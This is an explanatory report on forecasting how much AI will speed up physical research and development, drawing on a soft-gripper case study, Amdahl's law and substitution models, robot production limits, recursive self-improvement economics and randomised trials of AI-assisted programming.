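# Forecasting AI contributions to physical research and development

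## What is being forecast

Physical research and development (physical R&D) creates or improves machines, materials or physical processes, and requires building or testing in the real world. Examples include developing a new battery chemistry, a new robot arm or a better way to weld aluminium. AI systems already help with some of this work by writing software, running laboratory equipment and laying out circuit boards. A forecast of AI's contribution to physical R&D estimates when such help will shorten the time it takes to develop new hardware, and by how much.

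Much of the evidence concerns robots. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. Sensors take readings, a control system determines from them what the robot should do, and actuators, such as motors and grippers, produce the movement.

### A gripper project, stage by stage

A gripper is the part at the end of a robot arm that holds things. *SimTO-Robust* (Enkera, Pinskier and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a soft gripper that keeps its hold when objects differ in shape or the arm is slightly out of place. The project went through the stages common to most hardware projects.

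The team started with the design, fixing the region that a finger could occupy and the mechanism that would squeeze it, then used topology optimisation to find the shape. This numerical method divides the region into small cells (10,500 here) and calculates which should hold material. It is ordinary engineering mathematics and involves no language model, so the project is a fair baseline.

Design then alternated with simulation, in which a program computed how objects would move, bend and push on one another. In each round, the simulator closed the current gripper on an object and lifted it, and the optimiser used the contact forces to reshape the finger. A run had at most twenty rounds. Each simulation took up to thirty minutes, so a run covering five objects in one position could take fifty hours of simulation. Twelve such experiments produced 6,646 designs, and the team tested each design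 in 150 further simulated grasps, almost a million in total.

Fabrication sharply reduced the number of designs. The researchers picked 24 by hand, favouring long, grooved contact surfaces, and 3D-printed them in a flexible plastic along with 13 grippers for comparison. One-piece plastic fingers are among the easiest parts to fabricate. For robot hands with joints and linkages, *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists engineering problems that still limit how fast and how reliably an optimised design becomes a working prototype.

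Enkera and colleagues then tested each gripper on a real robot arm in 30 grasps, on five objects from six starting positions, and a person put the object back by hand after every attempt. The 24 new designs made 720 real grasps in total, compared with the million simulated ones. They completed the first pick-and-place in 86.2% of grasps, compared with 67.3% for an older family of designs. The best never failed but others did much worse, and the researchers conclude that their method improves the average without guaranteeing that any given shape will work.

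The last stage is redesign, and the whole project was a redesign of earlier work. The older family of designs came from the group's previous study, *SimTO* (Enkera, Pinskier and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the group generated 2,071 designs, each for one object in one fixed position, then printed ten and measured how much force each could hold against. They suspected that varying the position during optimisation would give sturdier grippers. The later simulations showed that the older designs were sensitive to position. They held on in 92.3% of grasps at the height the optimiser had used, but in only 43.3% when the gripper was raised by 14 millimetres. The two papers appeared in January and October 2026, and the second ends with a plan for a third round, with shapes that vary in all three dimensions.

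Good simulation can reduce the number of passes through this loop without eliminating them. *MELEGROS* (2025), a soft gripper with built-in optical sensors, took only four prints to develop because its sensor layout was settled in simulation first.

### Four contributions AI could make

The most modest contribution is to help people program machines that already exist. The arm in the gripper tests needed a program for its movements, and writing such programs, or even connecting a computer to an unfamiliar robot, can take days. Researchers measure this kind of help with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without access to AI on the same tasks. One example is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which two teams of the company's staff programmed robot dogs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its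 main label because the word implies an improvement, and a trial can also show no effect or a loss.

AI could also program the machines on its own, through a coding agent. This is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps with little human help. Companies are building ways to connect such agents to equipment. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that Anthropic had released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a framework for connecting AI to laboratory and factory equipment.

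A common measure of what an agent can do by itself is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would spend working on the task. An agent with a four-hour time horizon finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or a day. Because only working time counts, an unattended overnight print does not add to the task length, though it does delay the project by a night.

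Training a new control policy is a different task from programming a fixed routine. A policy is the program or trained network that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next action. Policies for delicate work normally rely on closed-loop control, which measures the result of each action and corrects the next one. Without it, a robot told to walk for five seconds would try to walk for the full five seconds even if something was in its way. Engineers often produce policies by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which software adjusts the policy to earn a higher numerical reward.

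Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *House of Dextra*, used reinforcement learning in simulation to train robot hands to turn an object between their fingers. The reward depended on factors such as the object's motion and the effort in the joints. On the real hand, the policy used only the positions of the hand's motors, with no camera or touch sensing. In simulation, the best three-fingered hand reached 1.85 radians per second before fine-tuning, or about 3.4 seconds per full turn. The hand they built took between 5 and 15 seconds on the objects for which they list times. The objects were different, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the simulation-to-reality gap, which is the loss of performance when a policy developed in a simulator runs on a real robot.

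A newer kind of policy is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that learns to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) sorts robots into stages, from fixed rules, through methods such as reinforcement learning, to models that combine language and vision, and describes the field as moving to the last stage.

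A forecast about R&D has to address whether people or AI do the engineer's share of the work. In robotics, that share is to build the simulated scene, write the reward, find out why the robot keeps dropping a ball, and change the training accordingly. People have trained robot policies with machine learning for years, and a better policy makes a better robot, but that alone does not show that AI is doing the engineer's work.

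Designing new hardware is the fourth contribution, and the one closest to the gripper project. In *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote every model, checking program and training script for a robot hand through 74 revisions, while a person chose the direction whenever the evidence didn't settle it. All the performance figures come from simulation. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes three small electronic devices whose prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

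Success in one of these areas is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic makes this point in its account of the robot dogs, separating the control of existing hardware from designing, building and improving new hardware. An agent could become excellent at connecting to robots and still be unable to diagnose why a printed finger sticks to a gear.

### Three things a study can measure

If AI helps at some stage, researchers can report the help as time per task, amount of output, or calendar time to a finished result, and the size of the benefit can differ greatly depending on the measure.

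The task speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. It is the easiest of the three to measure in an experiment, because a task can be finished in an afternoon.

Output is a count of what people or machines produce, such as lines of code, designs or experiments. More output is not always better. In Project Fetch, the team with AI took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished and wrote about nine times as much code, but some of that code was for side projects. According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, the board maker Diode Computers spent a year using earlier AI models to design many circuit boards that were 95% complete but unusable, and a count of designs would include them.

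The project speed-up is the calendar time a whole project takes without AI divided by the calendar time it takes with AI. Most people mean this when they ask whether AI will accelerate hardware, but researchers rarely measure it.

Fay and colleagues timed each stage of making one of the hands they built. The design algorithm took 6.48 hours, 3D printing 12 hours, assembly 0.8 hours and the transfer from simulation to the real hand 2 hours, for a total of 21.28. If an AI did the algorithm's part instantly, the task speed-up for that stage would be unlimited, but the project would still take 14.8 hours, a project speed-up of about 1.4. Printing would be the bottleneck, meaning the stage that limits the pace of the whole project however fast the others become. This is a favourable case for speed, because the team had already developed the kit of modular parts that the algorithm used.

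A forecast of calendar time must also define when a project is finished. For the three electronic devices, Diario TI reports Anthropic's statement that each board was ready to manufacture in under a day. Staff at Diode then assembled the boards. The prototypes work, but they have not been electrically validated or certified, so nobody could yet sell them. "Finished" could mean the design file, the working prototype or the certified product, and a forecaster who picks the design file will report a far larger speed-up than one who picks the certified product.

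### Vague forecasts and checkable ones

*2026*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, predicts a change that will "compress innovation cycles from months to hours" in software, models and even hardware. "Innovation cycle" could mean several things, so a supporter and a sceptic could both claim in five years to have been right. If it means one pass from generated design to working robot hand, Fay and colleagues had already got it down to hours in 2025. If it means the time from one published gripper study to the next, hours would be too short to print the grippers, let alone test 37 of them. If it includes certification, the limit may be a test house's waiting list.

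Another possible forecast is that, by the end of 2028, someone will run a randomised trial in which at least twenty teams receive the same written brief for a soft gripper, and the teams with coding agents will finish in at most half the median calendar time of the teams without them. All the teams would have standard design software, and half would also have the agents. A team would finish when it had a printed gripper that completed pick-and-place in 27 of 30 grasps. The test would use the same objects and starting positions that Enkera and colleagues used.

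The numbers are only illustrative, but each of them does a job. The brief and the grasp test fix the start and the finish. The threshold sits slightly above the average of the 24 printed designs, which managed about 26 of 30, and below the best, which managed all 30, so it is demanding and known to be possible. The comparison teams keep their optimisers, which stops the AI from getting credit for mathematics that engineers already had. A forecaster can put a probability on the statement, and a stranger can later settle it. (The trial might never take place, so a careful forecaster would give one probability for the trial and another for the result if it happens.)

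The probability should change, perhaps by a lot, if the forecast question measures working hours instead of calendar time. Working hours fall as soon as an agent takes over the programming, but calendar time also includes printing, waiting for parts and any time when the robot arm is broken. Someone who expects AI to transform engineering work and someone who expects hardware to keep arriving at its old pace may not disagree, because the first may be thinking of working hours and the second of calendar time.

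### Where evidence appears first

Results so far come mostly from software, simulation and automated laboratories, in which machines run experiments and software chooses the next ones. Attempts in these settings cost little and return results quickly, so an AI system can fail many times and still make progress. A program that crashes wastes only seconds and almost no money. In simulation, Fay and colleagues searched 2,000 hand designs as part of that 6.48-hour algorithm, testing them in parallel across 2,048 simulated environments. Printing all 2,000 at twelve hours each would take one printer more than two and a half years. An automated laboratory cannot speed up a chemical reaction, but it can start the next one overnight. Forlini gives the example of microscopes that search for a certain type of molecule at all hours with nobody present.

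Early evidence therefore comes mostly from the stages where mistakes do the least harm, and a forecaster who extends it to whole projects has to correct for that. Simulated results also don't reflect whatever the simulator leaves out. The one Wang and colleagues used omits manufacturing tolerances, play in the gears, stretch in the cables, heat limits in the motors and noise, any of which could spoil a grip. Data from real robots would help fill these gaps, but it is slow and expensive to collect. Stanford University puts the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes, each a record of one attempt at one task, while language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It also warns that simulators remain reliable only if engineers calibrate them against extensive real-world measurements.

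## How faster tasks become faster projects

Suppose a hardware project takes 100 days, and AI can help with 40 of them, mostly programming and analysis. If AI makes that work twenty times faster, the 40 days shrink to two. The other 60 days don't change, so the project takes 62 days and the project speed-up is 100/62, or about 1.61.

To put this generally, let p be the share of project time that AI speeds up and k the speed-up on that share. Count the original project as one unit of time. The untouched part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/k, so the project speed-up S is:

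S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and comes from computer design. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the original version, in which p is the share of a computation that can run in parallel and k is the number of processors.

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.4 that ceiling is 1.67, so a faster AI system could not do much better than the twentyfold one. Even a fivefold speed-up gives 1.47. Raising p to 0.5 and leaving k at 20 gives 1.90, which is above the ceiling for the original 40 days. A hardware forecast should therefore change less when a model gets faster at writing code than when AI takes over a stage it could not do before.

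The law also covers projects whose stages speed up by different amounts. Dividing each stage's share by its own k and adding the results gives the project's new duration as a fraction of the old one. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives upper bounds on the speed-up from very advanced future systems of about 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones. Both bounds are based on results from specific, often optimised settings. A project that is 40% cognitive and 60% physical would speed up by a factor of about 36 at those bounds, but by only 1.66 if the physical work stayed at its old pace.

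Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the project is fixed, but teams may change it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, cites the counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A gripper team with a faster simulator might keep its six-month schedule and try ten times as many shapes. The project would finish no sooner (a speed-up of 1), but the gripper would probably be better.

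### When thinking replaces testing

Faster thinking can change how much testing an engineering project needs, so a fixed division into stages describes engineering poorly. Simulation is the obvious way to reduce testing, as in the gripper project, but choosing experiments better can also help. A team that could work out which six of its 24 designs would be most informative might print only those. AI could also write the control programs for ten test rigs about as easily as for one, which would let a team run tests side by side if it had the money to buy the rigs.

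Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies it to AI research. For hardware it can take this form:

Y = (0.5·C^ρ + 0.5·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, C is the amount of cognitive work and E is the number of experiments, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is below zero, both are essential, and a shortage of either caps progress.

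If C rises tenfold and E stays fixed, then at ρ = −1, C^ρ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and Y is 1/0.55, or 1.82. Amdahl's law gives the same answer for p = 0.5 and k = 10, because the two formulas are identical at ρ = −1. Other values of ρ show what happens when thinking can replace testing more or less easily than Amdahl's law allows. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches √(C × E), or 3.16 in this example.

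| ρ | Pace with 10 times the cognitive work | Pace with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| approaching 0 | 3.16 | 10 | none |

For any ρ in this range, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work gives a pace between about 1.8 and 3.2. Two forecasters who disagree a good deal about ρ can therefore still expect similar results at first, but their forecasts diverge as cognitive work becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful.

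Extra experiments can matter more than extra thinking. At ρ = −1, a lab with ten times the cognitive work moves from 1.82 to 3.33 if it also doubles its experiments. With more cognitive work alone, it could never exceed 2.

### The evidence on ρ

According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. One well-known estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4, with a ceiling near 6. But most of these estimates are for the production of goods, and R&D may be different.

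*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) provides the closest estimate for R&D that needs equipment. It measures the stock of R&D capital in the United States from 1968 to 2019 and uses patent applications as the output. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which is equivalent to a ρ between about −0.43 and −0.25. In the formula above, ten times the cognitive work would raise the pace to between 2.4 and 2.7 times its original level, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it to between 5 and 16 times. Patent applications are a rough measure of ideas, and a national average may not fit a particular robotics lab.

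Direct evidence on AI research is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to test whether four AI companies shifted from staff towards computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In their first model the elasticity of substitution was 2.58 (ρ about 0.61), so computing and staff could readily replace each other. The second model allowed for the growing size of the companies' largest training runs, and so of the experiments needed to improve them. The elasticity then fell to roughly zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The data can't show which model is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year.

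The disagreement has a close parallel in hardware. If tests on a small sample of metal reliably predict how a whole wing will behave, experiments are cheap and researchers can learn a lot from them through clever design. But if the problems appear only in the whole wing, every informative experiment requires one.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in the economists' estimates. Longer-run studies find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually invent processes that suit whatever they have in abundance. The economists' studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers could become smarter and faster too. And most of the data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. Forethought's best guess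 for ρ in AI research is between −0.2 and 0.

That last figure probably shouldn't be applied to hardware. It rests partly on the argument that AI researchers can run smaller experiments and make every layer of their software more efficient, and Forethought itself notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent. The closest thing in hardware is a good simulator. Where one exists, as for rigid parts in simple contact, ρ may be fairly high. For wear, corrosion or glue, the older estimates seem safer to use.

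### Robots that build robots

All of this assumes a fixed number of experiments, but robots could eventually build more test rigs and more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories make robots that build further factories, each generation cheaper than the last. It suggests that some technologies may not advance faster until this process is under way, because they depend on physical infrastructure for experiments.

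The process would start with people. AI would direct human workers in real time, and Forethought estimates a one-time rise in physical output of about tenfold: a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling as people move into manual work. Robots would then replace the workers, and much later very small machines might build things faster still. (The top speed in the essay, with robots doubling in days or weeks, comes from the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats.)

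The speed of the robot stage depends first on how long the initial doubling takes. US manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half of its physical capital. If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and Forethought expects AI management to cut this to a year or less. A second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, stretches this to one or two years, before counting any savings on human planners and engineers. The essay's main text gives a figure on the order of a year, while its appendix concludes with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

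The other number is how many times production must double before costs halve. This took 1 to 2.5 doublings in past hardware industries and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Forethought guesses 1 to 5 for robots. Once a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots therefore grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the same growth takes almost sixteen years. Both starting points are compatible with the essay, which Forethought labels a rough research note.

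Even a vast number of robots may not speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. The gripper project had the same structure on a small scale. Five computers might have cut a fifty-hour run to ten hours by simulating its five objects at once, but the last round still could not have started until the previous one had finished.

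Trammell calls anything that allows more research to happen at once "parallelization technology". One example is an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes simultaneously. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort grows, progress can accelerate as the standard models predict. If it lags somewhat, progress accelerates more slowly. If it lags badly, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising. Trammell does not claim to know which will happen and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

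The usual reply is that a more capable system learns more from each experiment and so needs fewer of them. An engineer who knows a rope's strength and the weight it must carry can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while builders who don't know the physics might lose several. If a product now needs six two-week rounds of building and testing, a better designer might need only two, cutting the time from twelve weeks to four without shortening any round. Trammell accepts that AI systems could gain in intelligence and research judgement as well as in number.

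Learning more per experiment can save only so much time. Even a perfect designer needs one round of testing if a customer or regulator insists on it, and a three-month endurance test still takes three months. It is also unclear whether the gain from learning more would occur once or keep growing. If AI learned ten times as much from every robot built, a one-time gain would be equivalent to about 3.3 extra doublings of production. If costs halve with every three doublings, they would drop once by slightly more than half, then continue along the old curve. The advantage would keep growing only if AI could continue finding improvements where human engineers get stuck.

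### Gearboxes and factories

Forethought's estimates are based on costs and averages, so they can't show which part would run out first. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots were mostly for research and marketing. Output of arms, a mature product, was doubling about every eight years.

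Denain and Rivière then divided the world's annual supply of each component by the number that one robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. High-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, set the tightest limit. Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, which allows 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, allows the same number. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors at about 4.5 million. The real limits could be lower, because these figures assume that no other industry buys the parts, and more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière expect the supply to grow.

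Setting up factories adds a delay at the start. Building a new one takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though a car plant can be converted in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about twenty times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume ordinary human managers and workers throughout and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first waves of production. Their figures therefore describe the base from which an industrial explosion would start and don't rule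 one out.

These limits are loose for R&D itself. A laboratory might want fifty more robot arms for testing, but more than half a million are sold each year. A shortage of reducers would therefore constrain the mass production of humanoids long before it stopped researchers from running more tests in parallel. Specialised instruments could be harder to obtain.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

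The supply of cognitive work depends on how fast AI improves, and AI already helps with AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In the paper's model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one.

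The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given level of capability requires) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second number is the effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The third number is how much one extra point raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for it, but for the three numbers to multiply to 1, it would have to be 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% per point.

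Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models released more than a year apart, whose scores differ by 16 points. At the start of that period, the productivity gain from AI was not clearly above zero. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in a staff survey. Even that figure, which the researchers consider very likely too high, works out to about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

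The margin is thinner than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when the whole training process counts. Put that into the same condition, change nothing else, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Two of the economists, in a note that METR (2026) published, call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

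An acceleration in AI research might also do little for hardware, at least at first. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and they describe a possible future with breakthroughs there and slow progress in messier fields. In that future, C in the substitution formula would rise sharply while E stayed near 1.

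*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by linking the sectors. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough, but a hardware forecaster would still need to estimate that speed.

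### Where the inputs must come from

The inputs to all of these models have to come from separate evidence. The 40% and the twentyfold speed-up at the start were chosen for easy arithmetic, and using 70% instead of 40% in the same formula gives a project speed-up of 3. To estimate p, someone has to record how long each stage of a real project takes, as the builders of the modular robot hand did. To estimate k, researchers need trials on the specific tasks, since measured gains in software output are at best a partial substitute.

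The substitution parameter is even harder to estimate, because it describes what would happen if a lab changed its mix of inputs, and labs seldom do that in a way that allows a clean comparison. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' staff and computing power, which would be expensive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomizing computing budgets. A much cheaper option from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

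The question adapts easily to hardware. The head of a robotics lab could estimate how much sooner the next gripper would be ready with twice the engineers, twice the printers and robot arms, or both. Managers may be wrong about their own bottlenecks, so a forecast should give each input a range. If a lab expects to save a week with more engineers but two months with more printers, AI that only does engineers' work would probably save it little time.

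## Evidence from software engineering

Trials with programmers give the most careful estimates of k, the speed-up on the work that AI affects. Other studies of software show that the gain shrinks between a single task and a finished product.

### Two trials by METR

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had about five years' experience of their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed,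 most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of the time.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, a task speed-up of 0.84. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were further off than the developers had been, as economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

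Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the developers' expertise both contributed to the slowdown, which was greater on tasks the developers knew well. They say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

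METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to speed-up factors of about 1.22 and 1.04 on tasks, and both intervals include zero effect.

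METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If this developer had one such job and nine two-hour jobs on which AI made no difference, all ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer left out the long job, the trial would measure no speed-up.

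METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. The first trial may have had a milder version of the selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

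METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing people and tasks. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. Even 20% is far below what many users claim, though no adjustment can recover data on tasks nobody submitted.

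METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or without it, which would stop developers from picking tasks but give them more reason to refuse to take part. Hardware trials will have the same problem if hardware engineers come to depend on AI, so it makes sense to run them early.

### From code to finished software

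A trial of two-hour tasks can't show what happens when a whole company uses AI for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the main program.

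The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise reflects other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came over the following months, so a short trial could miss it.

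The extra pull requests seem to be substantive. Their median size rose from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine changes. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, though the smaller gain could have been chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were about ten years old on average.

The main burden fell on code reviewers. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up mostly by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share of changes it later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not detect code that is slowly becoming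 harder to maintain.

Some projects have not reduced human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each person contributed, so a few very active people may account for it.

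Nor does a pull request prove that anybody got better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They distinguished three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The estimates for developers who adopted all three fall steadily towards the finished product:

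| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's contribution drops most at the first step, between lines of code and working files. An AI tool can write fifty lines where five would do, and the lines are only useful once somebody has assembled them into a file that works. The next step is integration, where a change that works alone may conflict with a colleague's change, and somebody must understand both to resolve the conflict. Each piece of AI output then still takes human time to review. An agent can open ten pull requests overnight, but its colleagues have no more time to read them the next morning.

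The stages in the last two rows depend more on choosing what to build. A developer with spare capacity can add features to an existing project without an idea for a new one. Releasing a version also requires deciding that the features belong together and are ready for users. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, none of the three kinds of tool helps directly with these two stages, so any gain in them has to come from earlier stages.

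They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the substitution formula, a tighter limit than any of the economy-wide estimates. If the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. However, the estimate is for code and human effort, so it is not direct evidence about thinking and physical experiments. It also holds human effort fixed, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied reorganised its reviews within months.

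Releasing more software may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen in each since mid-2025, though the size of the increase varied a lot. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for internal use.

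### Inside an AI company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The 80% share also implies no particular speed-up, because engineers would save no time if checking Claude's code took as long as writing it themselves.

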